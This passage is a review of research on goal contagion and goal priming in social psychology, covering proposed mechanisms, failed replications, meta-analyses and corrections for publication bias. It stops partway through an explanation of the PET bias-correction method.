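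A second proposal is that the goal must come with a positive feeling. Aarts, Custers and Veltkamp, in *Goal priming and the affective-motivational route to nonconscious goal pursuit*, suggest that people are motivated to pursue a primed goal when positive feeling is linked to it or becomes active along with it. Custers and Aarts (2005) also reviewed the role of positive feeling. In the handgrip experiment by Aarts, Custers and Hans Marien (2008), which Papies and Aarts describe, words about exertion made people squeeze harder only when positive words accompanied them.

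This differs from prior value because the feeling can come from the situation. Few people already want to squeeze a handgrip, yet a few pleasant words led participants to put more effort into it. If stories can do the same, readers could take up goals they didn't have before. For example, a reader who has never thought of volunteering might start to like the idea after reading a story about someone who clearly enjoys it.

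The contagion studies support only the negative half of this idea. Aarts and colleagues cite research on evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like something less after seeing it paired with something unpleasant. They give the film *Fatal Attraction* as an everyday example. After watching a married man treat an affair as a one-night stand and the woman terrorize his family, viewers find casual sex less tempting for a while, even if they are unlikely to meet such a woman. The story about the expectant father seems to work the same way. But none of the six studies shows a story making a goal more attractive.

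### Mistaking someone else's goal for one's own

Kristin Laurin proposed in 2016 that people take up inferred goals by mistake. As Brohmer and colleagues summarize her proposal, people misattribute the source of a thought. Someone reading about Johan thinks of earning money because of the story, but mistakes that thought for their own wish.

Laurin's misattribution account explains why awareness should matter. Under the other two accounts, a reader who knew exactly why they were thinking of money could still want it. Under Laurin's, contagion should stop once the reader traces the thought to Johan. A simple test would be to tell some readers beforehand that stories can leave them thinking about other people's goals. Misattribution also fits the finding that only students short of money hurried. Someone who needs money will easily believe that a thought of earning some is their own, while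 someone with plenty is more likely to find it odd.

The account needs the observer to make a specific error, though. The reader infers that *Johan* wants *Johan* to have money, but ends up pursuing money for themselves. *Goal Slippage* (Michael and Székely, 2017) shows why this matters, using the example of infants who help. In experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, an adult reached for a pencil that was too far away, and 14-month-olds typically picked it up and handed it over. If infants caught the adult's goal the way readers are supposed to catch Johan's, they should want the pencil for themselves and keep it.

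Michael and Székely therefore distinguish goal contagion from goal slippage. In slippage, the observer represents an outcome (the pencil ends up in the adult's hand) without representing anyone as wanting it, and this is enough to make the observer start bringing it about. For some goals, the two processes lead to the same behavior. An infant who opens a cabinet door for an adult carrying books could be acting through either, because the books end up on the shelf whoever's goal it is. With the pencil, they should lead to different behavior, because contagion should leave it with the infant and slippage should put it in the adult's hand. Slippage also differs from altruism. If the adult loses interest, an infant acting through slippage should carry on anyway, and might even protest, whereas one who wanted to benefit the adult would have no reason to do either.

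The adults in the 2004 studies fit contagion better, since they hurried to get money for themselves. None of them was trying to enrich Johan, and they had no way to send him anything. The viewers of the film with the two balls also fit contagion better. They offered their help to the experimenter, so any goal they took up was a general one of being helpful, directed at a new person.

Michael and Székely also mention a version of the misattribution idea for infants. An infant that doesn't yet separate self from others very well may be unable to distinguish a goal it has identified in someone else from its own goals. Adults normally can, so misattribution in adults would have to be an occasional lapse. It should then happen more often when the observer and the observed person are easy to confuse because they are close or belong to the same group.

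### Shared groups and gratitude

There is some evidence for this. In *The influence of social groups on goal contagion*, Loersch, Aarts and colleagues (2008) showed 132 Ohio State University students a video of two men playing racquetball. In one version the men ran and dived for every shot, and in the other they gently hit the ball back and forth. An on-screen label identified the players with either Ohio State or the University of Toronto. The students then imagined coaching an American football team in five situations. In one, their team led by 17 points with 25 seconds left, and they rated how much they wanted to try for another touchdown.

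Students who thought the players were from Ohio State chose more competitive tactics after the competitive video than after the cooperative one (p = .006). The video had no detectable effect on those who thought the players were from Toronto, and its effect differed significantly between the two labels (p = .018). With about 33 students in each group, this study is larger than any of the six from 2004, and its comparison is more direct because the researchers assigned the label at random. But it measured imagined decisions. The video and the task were also both about competing at sports, so they were more alike than the pub story and the feedback on a mouse task in the earlier study of men.

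In a second study, 67 students watched an unlabeled version of the video and then played a game in which they and an online partner, actually a computer, fished in a lake of 100 fish. Students earned a profit for each fish they kept, but they and their partner would lose everything if the lake's population fell below 70 after both had fished. After catching 15 fish, each student decided how many to keep. Loersch and colleagues expected men to identify with the players in the video, who were male, and women not to. Men did keep more fish after the competitive video than after the cooperative one (p = .008), and women showed no effect. However, the difference between men and women was not quite significant (p = .066), and only 22 of the students were men, or about 11 for each video.

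The researchers also note that the effect in men came more from the cooperative video making them cooperative than from the competitive video making them competitive. When a study's two conditions show opposite behaviors, it's hard to tell which goal the viewers took up without a neutral video for comparison.

The third study was the smallest, with 35 students. Each worked on a large word search mounted on a wall, beside a confederate of the experimenters who quietly found two words for every one the student found. The 12 men felt worse about losing if they had watched the competitive video than if they had watched the cooperative one (p = .008), while the video made no difference to the 23 women. Losing should bother people only if they wanted to win, so this reaction is better evidence of a motive than faster word recognition, which could come from merely having competition in mind, but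 the result is based on only about six men per video.

The group explanation is also rather flexible. In the first study, women responded to the male players much as men did. Loersch and colleagues suggest that the university label made students sort people by university instead of by sex. That may be right, but researchers then have to know which group observers have in mind before they can predict who will catch a goal. Similarly, in Wessler and Hansen's experiments, contagion was associated with feeling psychologically close to the other student.

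Misattribution predicts these results, but so does prior value. Students at the same university tend to want similar things, so a fellow student's goal is more likely to be worth pursuing. Loersch and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the function of contagion. Group members who pick up each other's goals, and not just each other's movements, can divide the work and pursue the same end in complementary ways.

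Jia, Tong and Lee (2014) claim in *Psychological "gel" to bind individuals' goal pursuit* that gratitude makes people more likely to catch goals from others. Corcoran and colleagues similarly point out that it could do so at either step. Grateful people may be more sensitive to other people's experiences, which would help them infer goals. Or gratitude may strengthen uptake, because it brings people together and taking on each other's goals makes it easier to coordinate.

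Jia and colleagues are also among the few who have tested whether one step leads to the other. Their finding about the recognition of money words comes from a mediation test, in which researchers measure a suspected intermediate variable and check whether the effect shrinks once they adjust for it. But Jia and colleagues measured recognition speed without manipulating it, so the story could have changed something else that affected both word recognition and behavior. The test also can't show which step gratitude affects, since faster recognition could reflect either one.

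### Watching someone finish

Observing someone pursue a goal can also reduce the observer's effort. A goal usually stops influencing people once they reach it. McCulloch, Fitzsimons and colleagues (2010, *Vicarious goal satiation*) reasoned that if people take up the goals they observe, watching someone else succeed should have a similar effect.

In one experiment, 238 undergraduates pressed keys to show where colored shapes appeared on a screen. On the same screen, some also saw a video of a pair of hands solving anagrams at a computer. The hands sometimes struggled and sometimes gave a thumbs-up, and a thermometer showed their progress. In one version, the thermometer filled up and "The End" appeared. In the other, the video broke off while the hands were still typing. The students then worked on 50 anagrams themselves. Those who had seen the hands finish solved 72.25%, compared with 77.28%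 for those who had seen the video break off (a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations) and 78.58% for those who had seen no video (about 0.41).

The experiment is fairly large and the drop is statistically significant (p = .018 overall), but it isn't clear that goal contagion is involved. If watching someone work toward a goal makes observers take it up, the students who saw the unfinished video should have done better than those who saw no video. They did slightly worse, by an amount that could be chance. Perhaps the students couldn't try any harder, since the experimenters had asked all of them to do anagrams. Or perhaps the finished video discouraged students in another way, such as by suggesting that other people find anagrams easy. The students also did the same task as the hands in the video, whereas Aarts and colleagues changed the task to rule out mimicry.

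In a second experiment, 66 adults read a story online about Josh, who needs a signature from his manager, Brian, and goes looking for him. The search was either urgent or merely desirable, and Josh either found Brian or had to keep looking. Readers then completed word fragments, ten of which could form words related to the story, such as "Brian", "boss" or "look". When the search was urgent, readers formed an average of 3.12 such words if Josh had found Brian and 5.47 if he hadn't. When it was merely desirable, the averages were 4.25 and 3.94. McCulloch and colleagues conclude that observers who see only a weak pursuit don't catch the goal, so they have no goal of their own for Josh's success to satisfy.

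This second experiment has three problems. Josh's goal is explicit in the story, so readers did not need to infer it. "Brian" may come to mind more readily after an unresolved story because readers are still wondering what happens, even if they don't want to find Brian themselves. The degrees of freedom for the main analysis also imply 81 participants, but the paper reports 66.

Still, the idea is worth taking seriously because it makes a testable prediction. Aarts and colleagues never used a story in which the character succeeds. Johan hasn't left for the farm when his story ends, and Bas is still standing at Natasha's door. If observers take up a character's goal and the character's success can satisfy it for them, then students short of money should hurry after reading that Johan is about to start work, and hurry less after reading that he has come home with his wages. If the farm story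 only brings money to mind, they should hurry at least as much after the second version as after the first.

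## Goals activated by words, pictures and people

Goal priming leaves out the inference, because the experimenter brings the goal to mind directly. This makes it a test of the second step in goal contagion, which also needs a goal that has merely become active to start directing behavior. If the word "succeed" can't make people try harder, a story that only implies success has less chance of doing so. (A story could still do something a word can't, such as making the goal look attractive.)

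### The word-search experiments

The best-known procedure comes from *The automated will* (Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2001). Students get a word search, a grid of letters with a list of words to find in it. For some students, about half the listed words concern achievement, such as "succeed", "strive" and "win". The other students get words like "carpet" and "shampoo" in their place. All the students then do several more word searches as a separate task, with no mention of doing well, and the researchers count the words each student finds.

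The session ends with a funnel debriefing. The experimenter first asks what the student thought the study was about, then whether one task might have affected another, and finally how the first puzzle could have been related to the rest. Researchers exclude anyone who works out the connection.

In the first experiment, with 78 participants, those who had searched for achievement words found more words in the later puzzles. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, estimate the difference at 0.70 standard deviations, which is a large effect to get from finding a few words in a puzzle. In the second experiment, words about cooperation made people more willing to replenish a resource they shared with others.

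Neither result shows that the words activated a goal. The words might have activated only the concept of achievement, which could have changed how students saw the task, for instance by making it look like a test. Or the concept might have set off the behavior directly, through what psychologists call the perception-behavior link. The other three experiments were meant to distinguish the effects of activating a goal from those of activating only a concept.

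The third experiment used a delay. Some students went straight on to the test puzzles, while others first spent five minutes drawing their family tree. If the words had activated a goal and not just a concept, their effect should last through the delay, and it more than doubled. Other participants formed an impression of a person instead of doing puzzles. The effect of the achievement words on those impressions faded after the delay, as it should if impressions depend on an active concept. This is the strongest part of the 2001 paper, because the delay changed the effects of the same words in opposite directions.

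The last two experiments looked for signs of motivation that don't depend on what the goal is. In one, a voice told students to stop making words from a set of letters, and a hidden camera recorded whether they carried on. In the other, the experimenter interrupted the word task and later let students choose between going back to it and doing something more entertaining. Students who had seen achievement words were more likely to keep going after the signal and to go back to the interrupted task. Bargh and colleagues concluded that people pursue a primed goal in much the same way as one they have set themselves. This goes a little beyond the results, since "strive" comes close to meaning "keep going", and a student might persist because the word suggested persisting.

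### Parents, friends and photographs

According to the auto-motive model, other people can activate a person's goals too, as in the example of the student who sees her father's picture and gets out her notebook. Gráinne Fitzsimons and John Bargh tested this idea in 2003. In one of their studies, travelers waiting at an airport answered questions about either a friend or a coworker, and those who had thought about a friend were more willing to help with a further study. In another, students who wanted to make their mother proud did better on a verbal task after thinking about her. That same year, James Shah showed students words such as "father" too briefly for them to read. The effect on their commitment to a task depended on how close they were to their father and how much they thought he cared about the task.

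Of all the priming studies, Shah's come closest to goal contagion, because the goal relates to what another person wants. But the father does nothing in these studies, and students don't need to infer his wishes because they have known them for years. The effect depends on how close the student is to the father, which is hard to explain if the priming word simply activates its meaning, since that meaning is much the same for everybody. However, researchers can't randomly assign closeness to a father, just as they can't randomly assign being short of money.

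Gary Latham, who studies motivation at work, and several colleagues tested priming in offices and call centers, using photographs instead of words. In one experiment, employees of a fund-raising call center who saw a photograph of a woman winning a race raised nearly 30% more money than those who didn't. A 2021 meta-analysis by Xiao Chen, Latham, Ronald Piccolo and Guy Itzchakov put the average effect of priming achievement at 0.45 standard deviations across 40 comparisons, and at 0.68 across eight comparisons in workplaces. It also found stronger effects when the prime matched the work, as a picture of someone on the phone does in a call center.

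Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, found the workplace figure hard to believe. They cite a meta-analysis, with more than 16,000 participants, in which explicitly giving people a goal changed their behavior by 0.34 standard deviations. If both figures are right, a photograph that nobody mentions changes behavior twice as much as an explicit goal does.

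The selection of studies was also odd. One of the eight workplace comparisons had commuters at a station think of uses for a coat hanger, which isn't workplace performance. The selection also left out six comparisons that fit the description, including a near-identical version of the call-center experiment. Shanks and Vadillo combined 13 comparisons with 683 people in total, found signs of publication bias and low statistical power, and concluded that nobody has yet demonstrated goal priming in the workplace.

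A later paper, *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, added three studies and found an average effect of 0.44, almost the same as before. The similar result is little reassurance, because all three were laboratory experiments, and an average can stay the same even if the studies behind it share a bias.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

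Harris and colleagues tried to repeat the word-search experiment as exactly as they could. Bargh helped, but he had only fragments of the original puzzles, so they rebuilt some of the materials. They also made two improvements. Each participant drew a sealed puzzle from a box, so that the experimenter couldn't know which version they had. And each condition had five different letter grids, whereas the 2001 study seems to have used one. With a single grid per condition, students in one condition might do better later just because their grid gave them better practice, for instance if many of its words ran along the same diagonal as words in the test puzzles.

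The 48 students who searched for achievement words went on to find 17.81 of 30 words on average, and the 50 in the control group found 19.36. The difference was opposite to the predicted direction and not statistically significant (d = −0.24). In a second experiment, 66 students first drew their family tree for five minutes, which should have made the effect bigger. The two groups averaged 19.28 and 19.29 words.

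If the true effect were 0.70, the first replication had a 93% chance of detecting it and the second had an 80% chance. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that neither had even a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. Still, the first replication's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.15, which excludes even an effect of 0.35, about the average in the large meta-analyses of priming. The second is less informative because its interval reaches 0.45. Combining the original experiment with the first replication gives an estimate of 0.16, with an interval that includes zero. Harris and colleagues did not try to repeat the experiments on persisting and on resuming an interrupted task.

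The largest replication concerns a more general kind of goal. In *Increasing and Decreasing Motor and Cognitive Output* (2008), Dolores Albarracín and colleagues proposed that words such as "go" can activate a goal to be active in any way, and that other words can activate a goal to be inactive. In their seventh experiment, 98 people completed word fragments related to action, inaction or neither, then either doodled or rested, then wrote down their thoughts about a text. Doodling should satisfy a goal to be active, so people primed with action should have more thoughts if they had rested than if they had doodled. For people primed with inaction, resting should satisfy the goal and doodling should leave it unsatisfied. The results fit this prediction, but the three kinds of prime and two activities made six groups of only about 16 people each.

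A German replication with 105 participants did not find the pattern. Corker and colleagues then repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 5* (2020) with 1,690 participants at seven colleges and universities in the United States. Some participants completed word fragments as in the original, and others unscrambled sentences, in case the original method was too weak. The results largely matched the German ones, and the effects explained an estimated 0.14% of the variation under one method and 0.50% under the other. FORRT's *Increasing and decreasing motor and cognitive output*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists four attempts to replicate the 2008 paper. Three failed, and one had mixed results, finding an effect only under a revised procedure. Two of the four come from the Many Labs 5 project, so they are not all independent.

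### The walking study

These failures were part of a much wider dispute centered on a study that wasn't about goals. In 1996, Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students who unscrambled sentences containing words about old age walked more slowly down the hallway afterward. They ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time, and found effects of 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues used a larger sample and an objective measure of walking speed, and found no effect. They then led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others fast walking, and participants' speed followed what the experimenters expected.

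Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical review on a blog about replication, argues that the trouble started much earlier. In 1998, two Dutch experiments compared the same kinds of words and found effects of 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant. The researchers were mainly interested in whether thinking about one particular old person reverses the effect, and it seemed to. In other studies too, the basic comparison showed a weak effect, but another variable appeared to explain when priming worked, and the studies were published as successes.

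Replication Index pooled the 15 tests that existed by 2012, corrected for publication bias, and estimated an average effect of 0.42, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If 0.42 were the true effect, an experiment with 30 people would reach significance about one time in five, and two such experiments would both reach it about one time in 25.

Other famous priming effects have also failed to replicate. Shanks and Vadillo cite two very large replications, each run across many laboratories. One failed to find the effects of priming people with money, and the other failed to find that hostile words make people judge a stranger as more hostile. Harris and colleagues cite nine experiments, with 475 participants in total, that failed to raise people's scores on a knowledge test by having them think about professors.

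### What the meta-analyses found

The two largest meta-analyses nevertheless report a moderate effect. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers 352 effects from 133 studies that exposed people to words related to an action or goal and then measured their behavior. It includes only comparisons with a neutral control group, so a difference between people who saw "rude" words and people who saw "polite" ones, for example, didn't count. It also excludes measures of how easily a concept came to mind. The average effect was about 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.33 under a different statistical model.

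Dai, Yang and colleagues, in *Priming Behavior* (2023), extended that database to include pictures and primes that don't name any behavior. They analyzed 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37. The average was similar for what they call behavioral primes, which suggest how to act in the next task ("win", "run"), and nonbehavioral ones, such as "God", a banknote or a picture of an old person.

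Both teams also looked for signs that goals were responsible, such as weaker priming when people value the goal less. Weingarten and colleagues found an average effect of −0.06 in the 23 comparisons where participants placed a low value on the goal, compared with 0.33 in the 293 where nobody had changed its value or selected participants by how much they valued it. They also found some evidence that effects persist over time. *On Priming Action* (2016), a shorter summary of the same analysis, adds that effects seemed weaker when people had an opportunity to satisfy the goal first. People's expectations of success made no detectable difference.

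Dai and colleagues found that lower value weakened the effect of behavioral primes but not of nonbehavioral ones. They conclude that all primes work partly through association, while behavioral primes give people's goals more control over what happens. It is a neat result, and it would explain why "succeed" leaves someone cold who doesn't care about succeeding, while a picture of money might affect even a person with no interest in money. But only eight of the 862 effects involved lowered value. Dividing eight effects between two kinds of prime leaves very few for either, so this result can't support much. (Weingarten and colleagues counted 23 in a smaller database, so the two teams evidently classified or selected the studies differently.)

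Studies also differ in what they count as "lowering the value" of a goal. In some, the experimenters introduced a disincentive. In others, they selected people who already cared little about the goal, and those people could differ from the rest in many other ways.

Publication bias could also make value appear to be a clear moderator in the published record even if it had no effect. To claim that priming works only for people who value the goal, researchers need an effect in one group and none in the other. If journals prefer papers with this pattern, a null result in a low-value group is more likely to be published than an ordinary null result. Replication Index describes the same process for the walking studies, where failures were treated as evidence about moderators.

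### Can the averages be trusted?

The replications and the meta-analyses seem to contradict each other, and the main question is how much publication bias inflates the meta-analyses' averages. Weingarten and colleagues judged the bias to be minimal. One of their methods was trim-and-fill, in which researchers find gaps in the spread of results where small studies with unfavorable results should be, add imaginary studies to fill them, and recalculate the average. The psychologist Daniël Lakens objected that their methods were out of date and that every warning sign of bias was present.

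Dai and colleagues responded to the criticism by using a wider range of methods, including selection models, which assume that nonsignificant results are less likely to be published and estimate what the average effect would be if none were missing. The team also requested unpublished data, which supplied 23% of their effects. The average remained stable throughout. But these methods mainly correct for missing results, and are much worse at correcting for results that exist only because researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

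Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, guards against both problems. According to Replication Index, the preregistered studies in Dai and colleagues' analysis show an average effect of 0.02, which is close to zero. In a meta-analysis of money priming by Paul Lodder and colleagues, which Shanks and Vadillo describe, 11% of the preregistered studies had positive results, compared with 62% of the studies that were not preregistered.

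The true average effect is probably well below 0.37. Most preregistered studies are replications, and if people tend to replicate findings they already doubt, the effects that haven't been rechecked might be stronger. This may explain part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.02, but the gap is very large, and the replicators mostly chose famous findings that defenders considered solid.

Even if the published average is accurate, there is reason to doubt most of the individual studies. *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation*, a replication study, points out that if the average effect of words is only 0.33, earlier experiments probably overestimated their effects, and only studies with large samples will reproduce them. An experiment comparing two groups needs about 130 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35.

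### The defenders' replies

Bargh responded to the failed replication of the walking study on his blog in 2012. He wrote that the experimenter in the original study had not known which students had seen which words, so the experimenter's expectations couldn't explain the result. He also suggested that the replication might have failed because the instructions drew attention to walking, because putting a word about old age in all 30 sentences made the theme obvious, or because Belgian students don't associate old age with slowness.

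Most of Bargh's objections are unconvincing, according to Replication Index. Doyen and colleagues directed students down the corridor much as the original experimenters did. They also surveyed 80 people to find out what Belgians associate with old age, whereas the 1996 experimenters never checked what their own students associated with it. Nearly all the Belgian participants denied noticing any connection between the sentences and their walking, although some could name the theme when asked. Axel Cleeremans, one of Doyen's coauthors, later said that the team had run another replication to address Bargh's objections, and that it failed too.

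Bargh made a similar suggestion when he reviewed the paper by Harris and colleagues. Their experimenter had waited outside the room, and he thought this might differ from the original study and might matter. Harris and colleagues replied that other researchers were reporting priming effects in studies run over the internet, with no experimenter present.

Some replies concern replication in general. Simone Schnall complained that a journal issue devoted to replications had published them without peer review of the finished papers. Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack argued that a replication can use the same materials and still fail to create the same psychological conditions, because the materials mean something different to new participants. This is possible because a word can activate a goal only in people who connect the two. According to the situated inference account of priming, they must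 also mistake the thought the word prompts for their own.

But if this defense is right, and priming disappears when the experimenter leaves the room or when the sentences contain a few too many related words, then priming can't explain much of what people do outside laboratories, where nobody arranges the conditions so carefully. Goal contagion would have the same problem, because it is supposed to happen in everyday life.

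Bargh's other main argument was that dozens of studies using different primes and behaviors all supported the same idea, so one failure shouldn't count for much. Harris and colleagues explain why such conceptual replications are weaker evidence than they look. Researchers publish the successes as further support, but blame the failures on their changes to the procedure instead of doubting the original finding. A long list of successes can therefore build up around an effect that doesn't exist.

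In 2012 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in his book, proposed that the leading priming researchers settle the matter by repeating each other's key experiments with large samples, but they never did. When a journalist asked Bargh why he didn't rerun the walking study, he said he wouldn't ask graduate students to risk their careers on such stigmatized research, and added, "I don't think anyone would believe me."

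### Which kinds of priming hold up best

The most reliable kind of priming involves no goals. People recognize "nurse" as a word faster after reading "doctor", and researchers have replicated this many times in experiments with many trials per participant. The effect can be very small. Harris and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one such data set that put it at 0.06 standard deviations, far below the 0.5 to 1 reported in well-known studies of goal priming. They find it strange that words would affect motivation more than the recognition of other words, since a word seems much more directly linked to a related word than to a motivation.

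Of the primes said to change behavior, words that name a goal people already value have the strongest evidence. Weingarten and colleagues found stronger effects for valued goals than for less valued ones, and in individual studies a drink prime made people drink more only if they were thirsty. But no large preregistered study has confirmed the effect for achievement words, and direct replications by Harris and colleagues found no effect. The evidence for priming by close others comes mostly from the original 2003 studies, and the evidence for photographs at work comes mostly from small experiments with signs of bias. The evidence is weakest for money and old-age primes, where replications have failed to find effects that once looked large.

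As with the thirsty drinkers, the cue in the 2004 study of goal contagion seems to have affected only people who already wanted the outcome, in this case students short of money. If goal contagion is real but only about as strong as the average published priming effect, the 2004 studies were far too small to detect it reliably. The 2021 meta-analysis of goal contagion includes many similarly small studies.

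## Whether goal contagion replicates

Corcoran and colleagues in Graz ran the largest direct test of the money experiment. It was a registered report, so reviewers accepted the plan before data collection and a null result could not keep it out of the journal. Their first two studies showed that readers of a story about supermarket work infer the goal of earning money. Study 2 tested whether readers also take up that goal.

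### The money goal in Graz

Students answered questions online about how much they valued earning money. At least three days later they came to a laboratory, where they sat at computers behind partitions, wearing earmuffs. They had 30 seconds to read one of the stories from the earlier studies, about supermarket work or volunteering. After a short word task, they read on the screen that a clicking task would come next, followed by a chance of extra money if enough time remained.

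The researchers measured uptake by students' speed in the clicking task and their effort in the paid task. In the clicking task, students had to find and click on every character of one kind in a grid, over 15 pages. In the paid task, which everyone ended up doing, they had two minutes to count squares, circles and triangles, and the more pages they completed, the more tickets they received in a raffle for €50. Students had done a short round of both tasks at the start of the session, so the researchers could adjust for how fast each student already was.

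The planned analysis included only 300 of the 525 students who came to the laboratory. Some were excluded because they failed attention checks, did not finish the story in time, or suspected that it had influenced them. Many others had forgotten the code that linked them to their online answers or had misread a question. An exploratory analysis that did not use those answers included 78 more students, for a total of 378.

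The supermarket story did not make students work harder on either task. In the sample of 378, those who had read it were 0.12 standard deviations slower and completed 0.15 standard deviations fewer counting pages, but neither difference was significant. In the sample of 300, the difference in counting was opposite to the predicted direction, and its p-value of about .03 missed the threshold of .025 that the researchers had set because they were testing two measures. The story had no more effect on students who valued money highly, and readers who inferred the goal more strongly didn't work any harder. *Ripples in the pond* describes the evidence that inference leads to uptake as extremely limited.

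A nonsignificant result can mean that there is no effect or that there are too few data to detect one. To distinguish these, Corcoran and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The speed data were 6.87 times as probable if the story had no effect as if it had some effect, and the counting data were 4.71 times as probable. These figures depend on which effect sizes are considered likely. The researchers used a wide prior, which gives a lot of weight to large effects, so almost any result near zero will favor the hypothesis of no effect. A small effect in the predicted direction is a more plausible alternative, but a rough calculation from the reported test statistic suggests that the speed result is still about 14 times as probable if the true effect is zero as if it is 0.15 standard deviations in that direction.

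### Was it a fair test?

One objection is that the researchers changed the story. They removed the vacation and the friends because only 36% of readers had inferred the money goal when the story included them. The change should have made contagion more likely, since many more readers then inferred the goal. But it may also have made the goal less attractive, because a trip with friends gives the money a pleasant use. If adopting a goal depends on positive feeling, a supermarket job alone may not lead readers to adopt it. Study 2 can't rule this out.

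A more serious objection is that Study 2 didn't directly test the group in which the original effect appeared. In the 2004 study, only students who were short of money hurried, and they were in the majority. When Corcoran and colleagues asked about need for money in Study 1a, two thirds of the students in Graz scored in the lowest third of the scale. The researchers dropped the question because the answers varied so little. In Study 2 they measured love of money instead, with items such as "Earning money is important," which students with plenty of money can also agree with.

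The Graz study should still have detected an effect as large as the one reported in 2004. Suppose that a third of the students needed money and that the story made those students faster by a full standard deviation, roughly the difference that Aarts and colleagues found for clearing the message. The average effect across all students would then be about 0.33 standard deviations, and a sample of 378 would have had almost a 90% chance of detecting it.

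Corcoran and colleagues also consider whether mentioning raffle tickets for a cash prize gave everyone the goal of earning money, which would have hidden any effect of the story on counting. That is possible, but students did the clicking task before they heard about the raffle. The word task between the story and the clicking might also have interfered, but goals are supposed to last, and in 2004 the sex story still had an effect after five minutes of drawing.

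### Helping and studying

Corcoran and colleagues doubt that material more vivid than text would have made contagion more likely, because the same group had already tried it. In 2019, Brohmer and colleagues reported three studies of contagious helping, with 126, 162 and 371 participants. In the first, people read stories in which, for example, someone on the way to a meeting stops to help a stranger who has dropped a pile of folders. In the control version, nobody drops anything. Participants could then complete extra pages without pay for a student who had no funding. The other two studies used short video clips instead of stories.

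Neither the stories nor the clips made people more helpful, and the pooled effect was equivalent to zero. The researchers also measured how people divided hypothetical points between themselves and a stranger. Across the three studies, those who gave the stranger more were slightly more helpful, so the measures of helping could detect at least some real differences between people.

Wessler and Hansen ran two preregistered experiments, using an academic goal, to test whether people catch goals more easily from someone psychologically distant or close. People might infer a distant person's goal more easily, because they think about distant events more abstractly and so more in terms of goals. But they might adopt a close person's goal more readily because it seems more relevant to them.

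In the first experiment, 221 female students wrote about either how or why they do various activities. Writing about "why" was meant to encourage abstract thinking. They then read about either a studious or a sociable version of Anita, the student from the pilot studies, and wrote a few sentences about her. Next, they solved anagrams, which the researchers presented as a test of academic performance. Those who had read about the studious Anita found slightly fewer words (13.23 after "how" and 13.74 after "why") than those who had read about the sociable one (14.18 and 14.48), but the differences were not significant. Whether students had written about "how" or "why" also made no significant difference (p = .884).

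In the second experiment, the researchers told students in Salzburg that Anita studied either at their own university or in Vienna. The analysis covered 179 women, after exclusions mostly for not remembering Anita's university. When Anita was from Salzburg, participants found on average 15.26 words after the studious version and 13.33 after the sociable one (p = .076). When she was from Vienna, they found 13.92 after the studious version and 15.21 after the sociable one (p = .18). The difference between versions depended significantly on Anita's university (p = .027), but not after the researchers removed participants who suspected an influence (p = .062).

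Wessler and Hansen interpret this as support for closeness, and it resembles the finding of Loersch and colleagues that students responded only to players from their own university. But the story had no significant effect at either university separately, and much of the interaction comes from the reversal for Vienna. A distant student's goal should have less effect if it is simply less relevant, but there is no obvious reason for it to have the opposite effect. Students also didn't rate academic success as more important when Anita was from Salzburg. The pattern is weak evidence unless another large experiment finds it too.

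### What the studies show together

In a meta-analysis based on a 2018 literature search, Brohmer and colleagues combined 48 effects from 4,751 participants. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.40. Hedges' g is the difference between two group means in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By itself, this result would suggest that goal contagion is real but modest, and about as strong as the published effects of word priming.

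The average combines 35 effects from conventionally published studies, which had a mean of 0.42 (interval 0.34 to 0.50), with 13 from unpublished studies and registered reports, which had a mean of −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08). Publication bias is the most likely reason for the difference, since the results had little or no influence on whether the 13 effects were available.

Results also varied much less within each group than across all 48 effects. About 58% of the variation across all the effects was beyond what chance would produce, compared with 6% among the published effects and 15% among the rest. The small variation among published effects is surprising because those studies measured goals as different as casual sex and dieting, in very different ways. If goal contagion were real, one would expect some goals to spread more easily than others. Brohmer and colleagues think consistently selective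 reporting is the more likely explanation. For example, a study with 41 people per condition needs a difference of about 0.44 to reach significance. If most studies are around that size and significant results are more likely to be published, the published effects will cluster near that value whatever the goal.

### The funnel plot and the corrections

A funnel plot is a common way to look for missing studies. Each study is a dot, placed horizontally by its effect and vertically by its standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies are noisier, so the dots at the bottom should spread out evenly on both sides of the average, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak or negative results are missing, the lower left is empty and the dots shift to the right toward the bottom.

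The published studies of goal contagion show this asymmetry, and Egger's regression, a statistical test for it, was significant (p < .001). Brohmer and colleagues then used several methods to estimate what the average would be without the bias. Most of these methods are intended for conventionally published studies, so 0.42 is the right figure to compare their estimates with.

| Method | How it corrects for bias | Estimated g (95% interval) |
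|---|---|---|
| Trim-and-fill | Adds imaginary studies until the funnel is symmetrical | 0.33 (0.22 to 0.43) |
| P-uniform | Uses only significant results, and checks how far their p-values fall below .05 | 0.21 (−0.05 to 0.41) |
| P-uniform* | Does the same but includes nonsignificant results | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.29) |
| Selection model | Gives more weight to the kind of result that is less likely to be published | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.32) |
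| Hybrid | Assumes bias in the published studies and none in the others | 0.11 (0.001 to 0.23) |
| PET | Predicts the result of a study with no sampling error | −0.12 (−0.35 to 0.11) |

The selection model and PET disagree because they make different assumptions about why the funnel plot is asymmetric. The selection model corrects only for missing nonsignificant results, whereas PET corrects for any tendency of smaller studies to report larger effects. But if only a few nonsignificant results were published, the selection model has little data for estimating how many are missing, which is one reason its interval is wide.

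PET (the precision-effect test) fits a straight line to the relationship between each study's effect and its standard error:

predicted g = intercept + slope × standard error

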